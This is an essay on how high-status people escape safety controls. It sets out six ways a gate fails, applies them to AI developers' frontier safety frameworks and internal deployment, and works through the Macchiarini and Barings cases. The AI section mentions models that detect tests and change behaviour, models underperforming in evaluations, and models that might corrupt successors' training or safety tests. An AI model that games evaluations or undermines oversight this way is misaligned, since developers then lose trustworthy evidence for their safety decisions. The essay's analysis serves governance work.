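# Star performers and safety rules: how high-status people escape controls, and how AI developers can bind them

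## Safety gates and the ways they fail to bind powerful people

A safety gate is a point where work must stop until it passes a specified check. Banks, hospitals, research laboratories and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) all have them. Gates officially apply to everyone, but investigators in field after field have found that an organization's most valued people bypassed them, sometimes with their managers' full knowledge. AI developers face the same problem, because their gates must bind the researchers who build the most capable models and the executives who want to release them.

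A second signature on a trade is about the simplest safety gate. Suppose a bank requires someone outside the trading desk to sign any trade above $10 million before it goes through. A trader who wants to buy $15 million of bonds fills in a ticket and sends it to a risk officer, who checks it against the desk's limits and signs or refuses.

That small routine has five parts. The rule sets which trades need a signature and which traders it covers (here, all of them). The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether the work has passed the check, in this case the risk officer. She sits outside the desk because of separation of duties, the principle that nobody should both take a risk and record or approve it. The evidence is what she can demand to see, such as the trader's existing positions and a price from an independent source. If the trader supplies all of it, her signature adds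 little to the trader's own word. Stop authority is the power to halt work without the consent of the person doing it, and a risk officer who can only write a memo raising concerns doesn't have it. The override is a formal power to proceed against the gatekeeper's advice, which the bank might give to the head of trading. Having an override can be justified, since gatekeepers make mistakes and some decisions can't wait, but much depends on who holds it and whether anyone hears about its use afterwards.

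A safety gate differs from a good habit in that people are obliged to use it. Busby and Iszatt-White's *Rationalizing Violation*, a study of how people in one organization explained broken safety rules, defines rules by the obligations they place on members and by the organization's right to monitor members and punish violations. It also calls impersonality the central quality of rules, the source of much of their legitimacy and a protection against arbitrary management. A gate that makes exceptions for particular people is no longer impersonal, even if the written rule applies to everyone.

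Not every broken rule is a sign of privilege. Busby and Iszatt-White describe safety rule violations as common, and the research they review includes reasonable violations as well as dangerous ones, because rules are incomplete and sometimes get in the way of the work. An unsigned ticket shows favour only if the bank would have stopped a junior trader who did the same thing. Good compliance figures can also mislead. People often do what a rule requires because they would have done it anyway, and rule makers who then credit the rule are deluding themselves. A thousand properly signed tickets are therefore weak evidence that the bank's gate works. A better test is what happens when a valued trader wants to go ahead and the risk officer refuses.

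### Star performers

A star performer is someone an organization believes it depends on for results, money or reputation. The definition uses this belief, whether or not it is true, because colleagues act on it. A fund manager who has been lucky for five years gets the same deference as a skilful one, as long as nobody can tell them apart.

People most obviously gain this status through results. A surgeon attempts operations that nobody else in the hospital can do, or a researcher's ideas keep producing better models. People can also gain it through money, as when a professor's large grant pays other people's salaries, even if the professor's own research is mediocre.

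Formal rank differs from other sources of status because it comes with powers. A chief executive may be able to appoint the gatekeeper, set her pay, override her decisions and change the rule. A brilliant trader has none of these powers, so he usually gets past a gate by deceiving someone or because someone with authority gives way. One person often has several sources of status, as when a laboratory head made the discoveries, raised the funds and now runs the department.

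### Six ways a gate can fail

The table applies each way of failing to the bank's $10 million rule. All the illustrations are invented.

| Way of failing | What happens | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Open exemption | Someone has permission, stated or understood, to skip a check that others must pass | Everyone knows that the desk's best trader sends her tickets straight through, unsigned |
| Concealed breach | Someone breaks the rule and hides it from the gatekeeper | A trader copies the risk officer's signature onto a ticket she never saw |
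| Unenforced finding | Someone records a violation, and nobody makes the responsible person correct it | An audit lists forty unsigned tickets from one trader, and the next year's audit lists fifty |
| Override | Someone uses a formal power to proceed against the gatekeeper's advice | The risk officer refuses to sign, and the head of trading approves the purchase anyway |
| Rewritten limit | Someone changes a threshold or a measure so that what used to breach it no longer does | In the week a trader wants $15 million of bonds, the bank raises the threshold to $20 million |
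| Coverage gap | Nobody ever applied the rule to the activity | The rule names bonds and shares, and the trader has moved into options |

The cases that follow fall into these six categories, and a case can fit more than one. For example, if a trader hides a loss and keeps trading after an auditor finds it, the case involves both a concealed breach and an unenforced finding.

Distinguishing these failures matters because they have different remedies. More inspection should catch more concealed breaches, but it does not help when inspectors have already found a breach and nobody acted on it. The failures also leave different evidence. An override should leave a document with a name on it, while an open exemption may leave only a series of missing signatures that nobody asked about. If someone rewrote the limit, the records can show no breach.

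A standing habit of overriding the risk officer for one trader is hard to tell from an exemption. Organizations also have honest reasons to revise limits, since a threshold that made sense for a small bank may be too restrictive for a large one. A revision is more likely to be honest if it was made before anyone was close to the limit, rather than while a particular trade was waiting, and if someone with no stake in the trade agreed to it.

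### The gates at an AI developer

An AI model gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data, so its developer has to test it to find out what it can do. In these tests, called capability evaluations, the developer might check whether the model can break into a well-defended computer network or guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the number had more than doubled during that year. Each company writes its own framework, which describes the tests and measures that, in the report's words, developers "intend to implement".

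OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of a safety gate. It tracks the abilities of OpenAI's models in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the improvement of AI itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for instance, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target, and as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the policy is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

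At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different functions recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. This is like letting the bank's head of trading decide after hearing the risk officer's advice. The thresholds may not last. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI has since described the original framework, written largely in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

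Model evaluations are harder to interpret than the record of a trade. Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which can distort the results. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, if a model underperforms in tests, evaluators should either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability. Both options require judgement, and a score just below a threshold doesn't prove that the model's true ability is below it.

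Besides test scores, a gatekeeper can ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risk of an activity. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and gets rewarded for success), but it called full safety cases an aspiration. Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue. The gatekeeper can refuse because they haven't made the argument, whereas with only a test score she has to find a reason to stop them.

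Safety gates separate the stages of a model's life, which usually runs from research to staff use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, is organized around these three stages. Before each move, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. During staff use, it leaves the sandbox and employees try it on their real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Public release adds far more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm.

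### Models the public never sees

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by the developer's own staff or systems, before or without public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to think that this use carries real risk even before release.

The newest models are generally the most capable, and staff have them first. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of its Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. It then gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. A safety gate placed only at general release would not have applied to Mythos Preview.

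Developers also use internal models to help build other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists the privileged tasks that developers give them, which include AI research, generating training data, running evaluations and maintaining core infrastructure. A model that behaves badly could corrupt its successor's training data or interfere with the safety tests its successor has to pass. Employees are also a risk, because some can use versions without the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues consider what a malicious insider might do with one, from mounting a large cyberattack to stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. All of these harms could happen before a launch, and several would affect people outside the company.

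Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI developers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that third-party testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warned that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

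It is less clear how well the gate before staff use works, or whether some companies have one at all. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, April 2025) found that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reported that far less was still known about how developers make decisions about internal use than about public releases. Laws in California and New York now require developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for these plans.

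Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment, and the definition affects which models a gate covers. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when it is available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out publicly available models that also do privileged work in-house, so they define the term by the task. Delaney and colleagues include released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. If a rule covered only unreleased models, a researcher could give a public model broad permissions on the company's training systems without going through a gate or breaking the rule.

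The people who want a model to pass the gate for staff use are also its first users, and they include the researchers who built it and the executives who set the schedule. One proposal would stop them from controlling the timing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), suggests that a developer should use a checkpoint (a saved version of a model in training) internally only for safety tests until a fixed number of days after it files the checkpoint's digital fingerprint with an outside auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. It would apply once a model family had become substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. In an emergency, the auditor, but not the developer, could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke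 the decision.

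## Paolo Macchiarini at the Karolinska, 2010–2016

Medicine has had formal controls on experimental work for much longer than AI developers have, but Paolo Macchiarini, an Italian surgeon, got past nearly all of them in Stockholm. Between 2011 and 2013 he replaced three patients' windpipes with plastic tubes. He used a combination of techniques that nobody had first tried on animals, and all three patients later died.

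Macchiarini worked for both Karolinska Institutet, a medical university whose professors choose the winner of the Nobel Prize in medicine, and Karolinska University Hospital, a separate public body where many of the university's researchers treat patients. Each commissioned an outside inquiry in 2016. The university's report, *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case* (Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg, 2016), examined his hiring, his contract renewals and the complaints against him. Sten Heckscher was a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court. Kjell Asplund, a former head of the National Board of Health and Welfare, led the hospital's inquiry, and he and his team interviewed more than 60 people. *Fallet Macchiarini* (Karolinska University Hospital, 2016) is his full report, and *The Macchiarini case* (Karolinska University Hospital, 2016) is an English summary.

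### The hiring

Macchiarini owed his fame to an operation in Barcelona, reported in the *Lancet* in 2008, in which a woman received a specially prepared windpipe from a dead donor. The Karolinska Institute, a university in Stockholm, had 30 million kronor a year in government money for stem cell research and spent part of it on recruiting him. The Karolinska hospital also had reason to want him, because weak lung surgery had just kept it from winning back the right to do heart transplants. In June 2010, 14 people signed a letter that called him the leading researcher in his field and predicted a working transplant programme within three months of his arrival. None of the 14 shared his specialty, chest surgery. The university's recruitment committee then decided that it needed no expert assessment of him.

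The first check on Macchiarini was his references. In August 2010 a professor at the university, alerted by an Italian colleague, collected opinions from Florence, Barcelona and Hannover. Everyone praised Macchiarini's technique. According to Asplund's team, they also said he couldn't accept joint decisions and took on operations that were too risky, and the Italians added that he didn't care about ethics permits. A committee in Florence had questioned his CV. A surgeon in Barcelona told the incoming head of the Karolinska hospital's ear, nose and throat (ENT) clinic that Macchiarini could not be recommended "to any institution with a high reputation such as yours".

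University staff sought more favourable references for Macchiarini to offset the negative ones. They relied on one from a collaborator in London, who thought him difficult but manageable. They and the clinic's head got another from the president of the Tuscany region, who wrote nothing about Macchiarini's work with patients. Neither the outgoing nor the incoming head of the clinic interviewed him for the job. Heckscher and colleagues found that the content of the negative references never reached the university's appointment file or the recruitment committee.

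This was an open exemption, because the people running the process had the evidence and proceeded as if he did not have to answer it. The falsehoods that referees reported in his CV would count as a concealed breach, but the referees had exposed them before anyone signed a contract, so a more thorough background check would probably have changed little.

### The vice-chancellor's candidate

The second check was the university's employment rules, which delegated recruitment. But the vice-chancellor (the head of the university), Harriet Wallberg-Henriksson, had started Macchiarini's recruitment herself in autumn 2009 and stayed in personal contact with him. Heckscher and colleagues found that her role breached the delegation of authority and left people unsure who was responsible. The head of the department that would employ him had the impression that the decision was already made and the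 process was a formality. At his press conference, reported in Karolinska Institutet's *Heckscher*, Heckscher described emails in which a department head was told exactly what to achieve while being assured that she was free to decide.

A department head who believes her superior has already chosen the candidate has little reason to look for objections and some reason not to write them down. The inquiry judged that this could explain, but not excuse, the shortcomings below the vice-chancellor. Hans Wigzell, who ran the university from 1995 to 2003, said in Science Business' *Karolinska sharply criticised in enquiry into Macchiarini misconduct case* (2016) that with the vice-chancellor involved, people below became "a bit looser at following the rules".

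The leader's subordinates knew what she wanted and waived the checks for her, so her wish worked as an open exemption. It was not an override, because nobody formally overruled a gatekeeper. Her influence also reached the hospital. The new head of the ENT clinic signed the contract despite serious doubts and a damning reference of his own. Asplund's team attributed this to pressure from the university and to how far the process had already gone. They found no sign that the warnings had reached the hospital's director.

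The leniency continued after Macchiarini arrived. In 2012 he handed in a form declaring that he had no outside work. The form was in Swedish, which he had not mastered. The university had known from the start that he worked in other countries, but nobody asked him to correct the form.

### Three operations without ethical review

The first patient was Andemariam Beyene, a 36-year-old Eritrean graduate student living in Iceland, who had a rare cancer of the windpipe. Macchiarini had come to Stockholm to work with donor windpipes, but finding one could have taken six months, so he ordered a plastic one from London instead. Staff seeded it with cells from Beyene's bone marrow in a rotating chamber and gave him drugs meant to stimulate growth, hoping that a living airway lining would cover the plastic. Macchiarini operated on 9 June 2011.

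Christopher Lyles, a 30-year-old American who also had windpipe cancer, followed in November 2011. The third patient, Yesim Cetir, was a 22-year-old from Turkey, where surgeons had damaged her windpipe during an operation for excessive hand sweating. She received a plastic windpipe in August 2012 and, when it began to collapse, a second one in July 2013.

Tissue samples from the transplants never clearly showed a normal airway lining. Beyene suffered repeated infections and died on 30 January 2014. The autopsy found the tube almost entirely loose and no remaining cancer. Lyles died suddenly in March 2012, apparently without an autopsy, so the cause is unknown. Cetir spent three years in the hospital and had nearly 200 procedures. She received donor organs in the United States in 2016 and died in 2017, according to Medical Brief. The BBC's *Paolo Macchiarini* reported that nine people worldwide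 had received synthetic windpipes and that seven of them had died by September 2016.

Swedish law requires an ethical review board to approve research on people before it starts, but nobody applied for approval. The former head of the ENT clinic, whom his successor had put in charge of setting up Macchiarini's practice, made informal enquiries instead, mostly by phone. Asplund's team heard conflicting accounts of these calls. The former head understood that life-saving treatment needed no permits, but the official he spoke to at the Medical Products Agency remembered saying that somebody would have to look into the question. The review board's scientific secretary wrote back that the board could not give advance rulings and that he was replying in a private capacity. The hospital's director believed that all the permits were in place.

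At first this was a coverage gap, because the hospital classed the operations as care and so never applied the rules for research. But the people who chose that label were the ones the rules would have checked. In April 2012 agency staff told Macchiarini in a telephone meeting that the seeded windpipe counted as a medicine and needed a permit. He implanted one in Cetir four months later. From then on the case looks more like an unenforced finding, because an authority had told Macchiarini about the rule he was breaking and no one made him comply.

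An ethics board would also have asked for animal evidence. Other groups had tested synthetic windpipes on animals with very mixed results, and the plastics had passed laboratory safety tests. But Macchiarini's group had not begun animal studies of the method when it carried out the first three transplants, and it had only some short-term results from rats before the fourth.

No one at the hospital was responsible for demanding such evidence, so this check failed because of a second gap in coverage. Specialists met to discuss Beyene and Lyles but never discussed the scientific basis of the operation, and there is no record of such a meeting about Cetir. The hospital's director assumed that a method backed by so many experts must have been tested on animals. Years later, a television journalist pressed Macchiarini on the point. According to the BBC, he answered, "We didn't do any animal study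 that involves large animals," and added that there had been no time.

### The defence of compassionate care

For years, the hospital and the university both defended the operations by arguing that the patients were dying and had run out of established treatments. They said the surgery was therefore compassionate use, meaning an unproven treatment given on humanitarian grounds when nothing else is left, and that the research law did not apply. Speaking of Beyene on Swedish television, Macchiarini asked, "Do you just leave him dying at that young age?" He also said that 30 or more professionals had taken part in the decision, and that applying for ethical permission was the administration's job.

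This argument had some merit. An American hospital had recommended only palliative care for Beyene, and his cancer and Lyles's would very likely have killed them eventually. Asplund's team accepted that the decisions had a large humanitarian element but rejected the conclusion the Karolinska hospital drew from it. None of the three patients faced an immediate threat to life before surgery. Lyles arrived in good general condition, and the Karolinska assessed Cetir in March 2012 but did not admit her until July. Asplund also held that a humanitarian motive does not reduce the need for review, since the law counts scientifically based development as research. He thought it very unlikely that a board would have approved the operations on the evidence available in 2011.

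According to Asplund's full report, when Iceland's public health insurer learned that the hospital planned a transplant for Beyene, it made the hospital's director sign an agreement that Iceland would pay only for the evidence-based part of his treatment. The hospital then insisted for years that the whole treatment was healthcare, which is hard to reconcile with its director having signed a document that separated proven from unproven care.

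The emergency argument also gets weaker each time someone uses it. One desperate patient may leave no time for an application, but by the second and third, the operations have become a programme. Heckscher and colleagues held that once it was clear more operations would follow, the university also had a duty to ensure that those operations complied with the rules. The surgeons should at least have taken account of what had happened to Beyene before operating again. Asplund found that they had either not gathered enough information about his progress or not given it enough weight. He suspected that overly positive accounts of Beyene's progress had kept colleagues from questioning the next two transplants.

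### One surgeon, two clinics

Macchiarini's post made him unusually hard to supervise. The obvious place for a chest surgeon was the thoracic clinic in Solna, but the university's leaders pushed for the ENT clinic in Huddinge, on the other side of Stockholm. Asplund's team could not establish why. Huddinge lacked the equipment for the largest airway operations, so Macchiarini did three of his four transplants, and most of his other surgery, in Solna.

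The head of the ENT clinic was formally Macchiarini's manager. He had assigned his own predecessor and two senior doctors to support Macchiarini, an arrangement he called a lifebuoy. It did little good because it was based in a building where Macchiarini rarely operated. The head of the thoracic clinic was responsible for patient safety in Solna but had neither hired nor employed Macchiarini. When Macchiarini performed Cetir's transplant there, nobody had told the head of the ENT clinic. Each manager could reasonably think the other was supervising him. Macchiarini also worked only part-time in Stockholm, operated in Russia, and was often impossible to reach when his patients got worse.

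The specialists who attended the meetings supported the operations without taking charge of them, and everyone else could cite the meetings as justification. Asplund still held Macchiarini ultimately responsible as the operating surgeon, and held the two clinic heads responsible for safety in their own departments.

### The hospital lets him go and the university keeps him

In spring 2013 the head of the thoracic clinic barred Macchiarini from further operations there but let him continue treating Cetir, who received her second plastic windpipe that July. Asplund's team found no formal record of the ban, only references to it in emails. The ENT clinic wanted to soften the ban. Its former head warned his successor that if Macchiarini left because he couldn't operate, they would lose clinical expertise, a laboratory, two research posts and a place in cell therapy. His list fairly describes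 what makes someone a star performer, but it doesn't include whether the transplants worked.

That October Macchiarini presented his results to the doctors involved. Afterwards the head of the thoracic clinic told him that the joins between plastic and tissue separated over time, that holes opened into neighbouring organs, and that the method needed testing on large animals before anyone could ethically use it on another patient. Hospital and university leaders nevertheless agreed at a later meeting to extend his appointment at the ENT clinic, with conditions. The hospital's director blocked the extension despite pressure from the university, and the post lapsed on 30 November 2013.

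Contract renewal was the only control that worked in this case, and it worked only at the hospital. The hospital's director had real authority to stop Macchiarini and had never sponsored him. He told Asplund that recruiting solitary international stars had not been part of his strategy.

The university renewed the contract in 2013 without evaluating Macchiarini's work, even though Italian authorities had put him under house arrest the previous autumn and the hospital was raising objections. His department asked him to describe his own achievements, had the text translated and used it to support the renewal. There was no separation of duties, because the man under review supplied the evidence. Heckscher and colleagues again traced the laxity to the university's leaders. Wallberg-Henriksson and her successor, Anders Hamsten, had both made it plain that they wanted a permanent professorship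 for him, which in effect exempted him from review.

The university kept him on again in 2015, still without an independent evaluation. The inquiry was less critical of that decision. By then every outside expert had ranked him first for a possible permanent chair, and the vice-chancellor had cleared him of misconduct, so the inquiry thought it not unreasonable for the university to take another year to think.

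### The complaints and the clearance

Misconduct complaints had begun early. Pierre Delaere, a Belgian airway surgeon, wrote to the vice-chancellor in September 2011 about suspected fraud in the paper on the Barcelona patient, and the university referred him to Barcelona. He wrote again in 2013 and 2014, and the university's ethics council eventually found no grounds for his suspicion. In 2023, Sweden's national misconduct board considered allegations that a 2014 follow-up paper on the same transplant had not mentioned a stent, a tube that holds an airway open, which doctors had inserted within four months of the operation (Nämnden för prövning av oredlighet i forskning, 2023).

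Unlike Delaere, three surgeons and an anaesthetist from the thoracic clinic had access to the patients' records. On 18 August 2014 they sent Hamsten an analysis of six papers, showing where the published accounts differed from those records. Hamsten appointed Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor of surgery from Uppsala, who delivered his report, Karolinska Institutet's *Särskilt yttrande i ärende Dnr* (2015), in May 2015. He concluded that the four were largely right and that Macchiarini had committed misconduct.

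In August 2015 Hamsten cleared Macchiarini anyway. He cited new material in Macchiarini's reply as critical to the decision but never asked for Gerdin's opinion of it. Heckscher and colleagues called the decision poorly justified. They also found that the university had not turned to the national Central Ethical Review Board in any of the six misconduct cases against Macchiarini, although the regulations directed it to.

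This was an override, and Hamsten was also judging a man whose contract he had helped to renew. Gerdin told Science Business that Hamsten had at first believed things were not so bad and that people were making up some of the stories. Gerdin may well be right, but a sponsor should not judge his own recruit, even if he sincerely believes in him.

Meanwhile, the hospital investigated the four doctors who had complained. They had opened some of the three patients' files in June and July 2014, with relatives' consent, but the ethics board they had applied to did not approve their study of the files until October. Macchiarini had not applied to an ethics board before operating on the patients. In December, extracts from the files appeared on Retraction Watch, a website that follows withdrawn papers. The doctors denied supplying them. The hospital checked who had opened the records, reported the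 leak to the police and gave the doctors a "corrective talk", its mildest form of discipline. The doctors said the hospital had first threatened to dismiss them. Their union had heard only of formal warnings, and it persuaded the hospital to be more lenient. The police closed the case because they couldn't tell who had passed on the extracts.

The hospital did have a rule to enforce, but it acted within months against the complainants for accessing medical files early, even though it acknowledged their good purpose. It had gone three years without asking for ethical review of the surgery itself. Asplund's team wrote that staff could see this as repression of whistleblowers. The complainants' motives were probably mixed, though that did not affect whether the papers matched the records. The surgeons among them had once been enthusiasts, and one was in a dispute with Macchiarini's assistant,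 who had accused him of plagiarism in a grant application. The vice-chancellor found the surgeon careless but not guilty of misconduct.

### The documentary, the rulings and the courts

Swedish television broadcast a three-part documentary, *The Experiments*, in January 2016. Its maker, Bosse Lindquist, had found old footage from a camera inside Beyene's airway. Macchiarini's papers had described that airway as "almost normal", but according to the BBC, the footage showed scar tissue blocking the way to one lung and a hole at the end of the plastic tube. Hamsten resigned, the university dismissed Macchiarini in March, and the government removed the remaining members of the university's board in September.

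That month the Central Ethical Review Board found misconduct in a paper of his about transplants in rats. A year later Karolinska Institutet (2017) reported that an investigation of his animal experiments had found poor or missing records and an abdication of responsibility at several levels. In June 2018 the university reversed Hamsten's clearance of Macchiarini and found misconduct in six papers.

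Prosecutors charged Macchiarini with aggravated assault on all three patients. On 16 June 2022 Solna District Court gave him a conditional sentence for causing bodily harm to one of them and cleared him over the other two. Prosecutors appealed and asked for a prison sentence (Åklagarmyndigheten, *Appeal to the Court of Appeal in high-profile synthetic trachea case*). On 21 June 2023 the Svea Court of Appeal (2023) convicted him of three counts of gross assault and sentenced him to two years and six months in prison.

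The appeal judges rejected the claim that Beyene's and Lyles's transplants were emergencies. They accepted it for Cetir, who had lost her right lung in an operation by Macchiarini two weeks before the transplant, but still found her transplant indefensible. They did not doubt that he had hoped his method would work, but concluded that he had understood the risk of harm and been indifferent to it. The court said the patients could have lived for "a not insignificant amount of time" without the surgery, as quoted in Newsday's *Swedish appeals court ups surgeon's sentence for harm during experimental windpipe transplants*. Macchiarini denied any crime. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in October 2023, which made the sentence final.

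The hospital never stood trial. Two state agencies had reported it to the police in 2015 over the missing permits and missing ethical review. Prosecutors dropped both cases, the permit case because the time limit for bringing charges had run out.

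## Nick Leeson at Barings, 1992–1995

Unlike Macchiarini, who operated in front of his colleagues, Nick Leeson hid most of his work. He traded in Singapore for the London merchant bank Barings, and could hide his trades because he also ran the office that recorded them. His losses forced the 233-year-old bank into administration on 26 February 1995, when he was 28. Six months earlier, Barings' own auditors had identified his dual role as a weakness and recommended ending it. The official account of the collapse is *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), by the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision.

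### The job and the trades

Leeson became general manager and head trader of a small subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore, in 1992. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something on a later date at a price fixed now. Contracts on the Nikkei 225, an index of leading Japanese shares, traded both in Osaka and on the Singapore exchange, SIMEX, and the two prices sometimes differed. Leeson's job was to buy contracts where they were cheaper, sell the same number where they were more expensive, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. Barings called this switching, but it is generally known as arbitrage.

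Suppose the future costs 18,000 in Singapore and 18,010 in Osaka. Leeson buys in Singapore and sells in Osaka, making a small profit of 10 points with little risk. If Japanese shares crash the next day, he loses on the first trade but gains as much on the second, so he still keeps the 10 points.

Leeson was actually betting on the direction of the market, using account 88888, which London didn't know about. He also sold options, which his mandate never allowed. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell at a set price, and Leeson sold them in pairs that made money for him only if the Nikkei stayed roughly where it was. On 17 January 1995 an earthquake struck Kobe, and the following Monday the index fell 1,000 points. Leeson bought huge numbers of futures, apparently to prop up the market or because he expected it to recover. According to *Not Just One Man*, a teaching case that reproduces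 tables from the official report, Barings' managers believed on 24 February that the bank was 30,112 contracts short in Singapore, so it would gain if the index fell. In fact it was 21,928 contracts long, so it lost money when the index fell.

### Turning a loss into a profit

Leeson ran both the front office, which makes the trades, and the back office, which confirms them, records them and handles the payments. Separation of duties works in a trading firm because the back office compares the trader's version of each trade with the exchange's.

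Leeson's main method used cross trades, in which one exchange member is both buyer and seller. SIMEX permitted these at the market price if the member had first offered the trade to the rest of the floor. The following example illustrates his method with invented figures. On a day when the switching account has really lost ¥4 million, Leeson has it sell 100 contracts to account 88888 at the market price of 18,000. He then tells the settlement staff to enter the price as 18,200. Each point on a SIMEX contract was worth ¥500, so the extra 200 points on 100 contracts come to ¥10 million.

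| | Switching account, which London sees | Account 88888, which London doesn't see | Barings as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trading result | −¥4 million | 0 | −¥4 million |
| Effect of the false price | +¥10 million | −¥10 million | 0 |
| Total | +¥6 million | −¥10 million | −¥4 million |

Barings' London office sees a profit of ¥6 million on a day when the bank lost ¥4 million. An independent settlement clerk would have seen that the exchange recorded a price of 18,000 while the ticket said 18,200, and would have asked why. The clerk wouldn't have needed to understand Japanese shares or suspect Leeson.

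On 23 January 1995, Leeson crossed 3,000 contracts at 17,810 and had them booked at an average of 18,815, which moved about ¥1.5 billion of apparent profit into the switching account. His staff split the total into several trades so it would look like a day's ordinary arbitrage.

Leeson also had to hide account 88888. In July 1992 he asked a systems consultant to remove it from the daily reports to London. Staff shredded the office copy of the account's statements on his standing orders, according to *How Leeson's deceit went unchecked for months* (Gleeson, 1995), which drew on a confidential report for Barings' administrators. At the end of each month, false entries reduced the account's deficit to a size that genuine errors might explain, and staff reversed them a day or so later.

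The Board's figures show how far the reported results were from the true ones.

| Period | Profit Leeson reported | True result | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, to the collapse | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

The total includes about £2 million from 1992. Closing out the positions raised the final loss to £927 million, against group capital of about £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

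### Profits that low-risk trading could not explain

Barings thought Leeson had earned about half of the firm's profits in 1994. Managers proposed paying him a £450,000 bonus, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*.

Anyone who understood the trade could have made a rough check without seeing Leeson's books. Multiplying the usual price gap by the number of contracts gives a rough ceiling on what honest switching can earn. A 10-point gap on 100 contracts is worth ¥500,000 before costs, and the false price in the example above adds 20 times that amount. Senior managers never properly analysed the profits at their committee meetings and didn't know which contracts had produced them. They assumed that most came from the Nikkei, but for 1994 Leeson reported $7.36 million from it and $37.5 million from Japanese government bond futures.

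The chairman, Peter Baring, told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". His deputy, Andrew Tuckey, remembered a general discussion of whether the earnings would last: "if we can do it, can't somebody else do it?" Tuckey went on to ask how Barings could protect its position. He might instead have asked why rivals with more capital and larger trading teams were not making this kind of money from the same simple trade.

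Leeson's superiors in London, Ron Baker and Mary Walz, explained the profits by saying they had thought good communication between Barings' offices and a large flow of client orders gave Singapore an edge. The Board thought this suggested they didn't understand the business, since both exchanges were open and competitive. Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that in the Board's view managers should have regarded the profits as "abnormal and questionable" (Hansard (1995)).

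Profits of that size could have meant that Leeson was gifted, that he was taking risks he hadn't declared, or that the books were wrong. His managers concluded that he was gifted, based on books that he kept. The Independent's *Dutch clinch Barings deal* called him the office's "star trader", though he had lost money in every year he worked there.

### The internal audit of 1994

In the summer of 1994 Barings' group auditor, James Baker, examined the Singapore office and wrote a 24-page report. He and his team called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned of a significant risk that Leeson could override the controls. They recommended that Leeson stop supervising the back-office staff, signing cheques, and signing off the SIMEX and bank reconciliations, which compare two sets of records. In the example above, an honest reconciliation with SIMEX's records would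 have exposed the false price.

The auditors saw that Leeson had the opportunity to commit fraud, but they did not discover that he was committing it. Their report said that the bank could maintain its profitability if he "is retained as long as possible", and that losing him to a competitor would make the subsidiary's profits erode faster. Because the back office lacked experienced senior staff, they accepted that he would have to stay involved in the detailed running of both the front and back offices. A manager could read the report as advice to take away his powers or as advice not to upset him.

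The auditors were wrong to judge Leeson's value by his reported profits, because they had just warned that he could override the controls on the records behind them. He cost the bank £185 million in the year they recommended keeping him. If they had treated his profits as unverified until someone else had run the back office for a few months, they would have had much less reason to fear losing him.

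Simon Jones, the subsidiary's finance director, told the auditors that Leeson would "with immediate effect" cease to perform the four functions, but Leeson gave up none of them. Jones explained why years later, when Barings' creditors sued its former auditors, Deloitte & Touche. According to The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*, he testified that the chief executive, Peter Norris, had ordered him to deal with problems in New York first. The final report had reached his office on 1 November in a confidential envelope addressed to a manager who was away. When the judge asked why he hadn't just sent it to Leeson and told him to get on with it, Jones said, "I prioritised wrongly." Jones had reason to shift blame to Norris, whom he accused of shifting blame to him, but his explanation did not involve Leeson's value to the bank.

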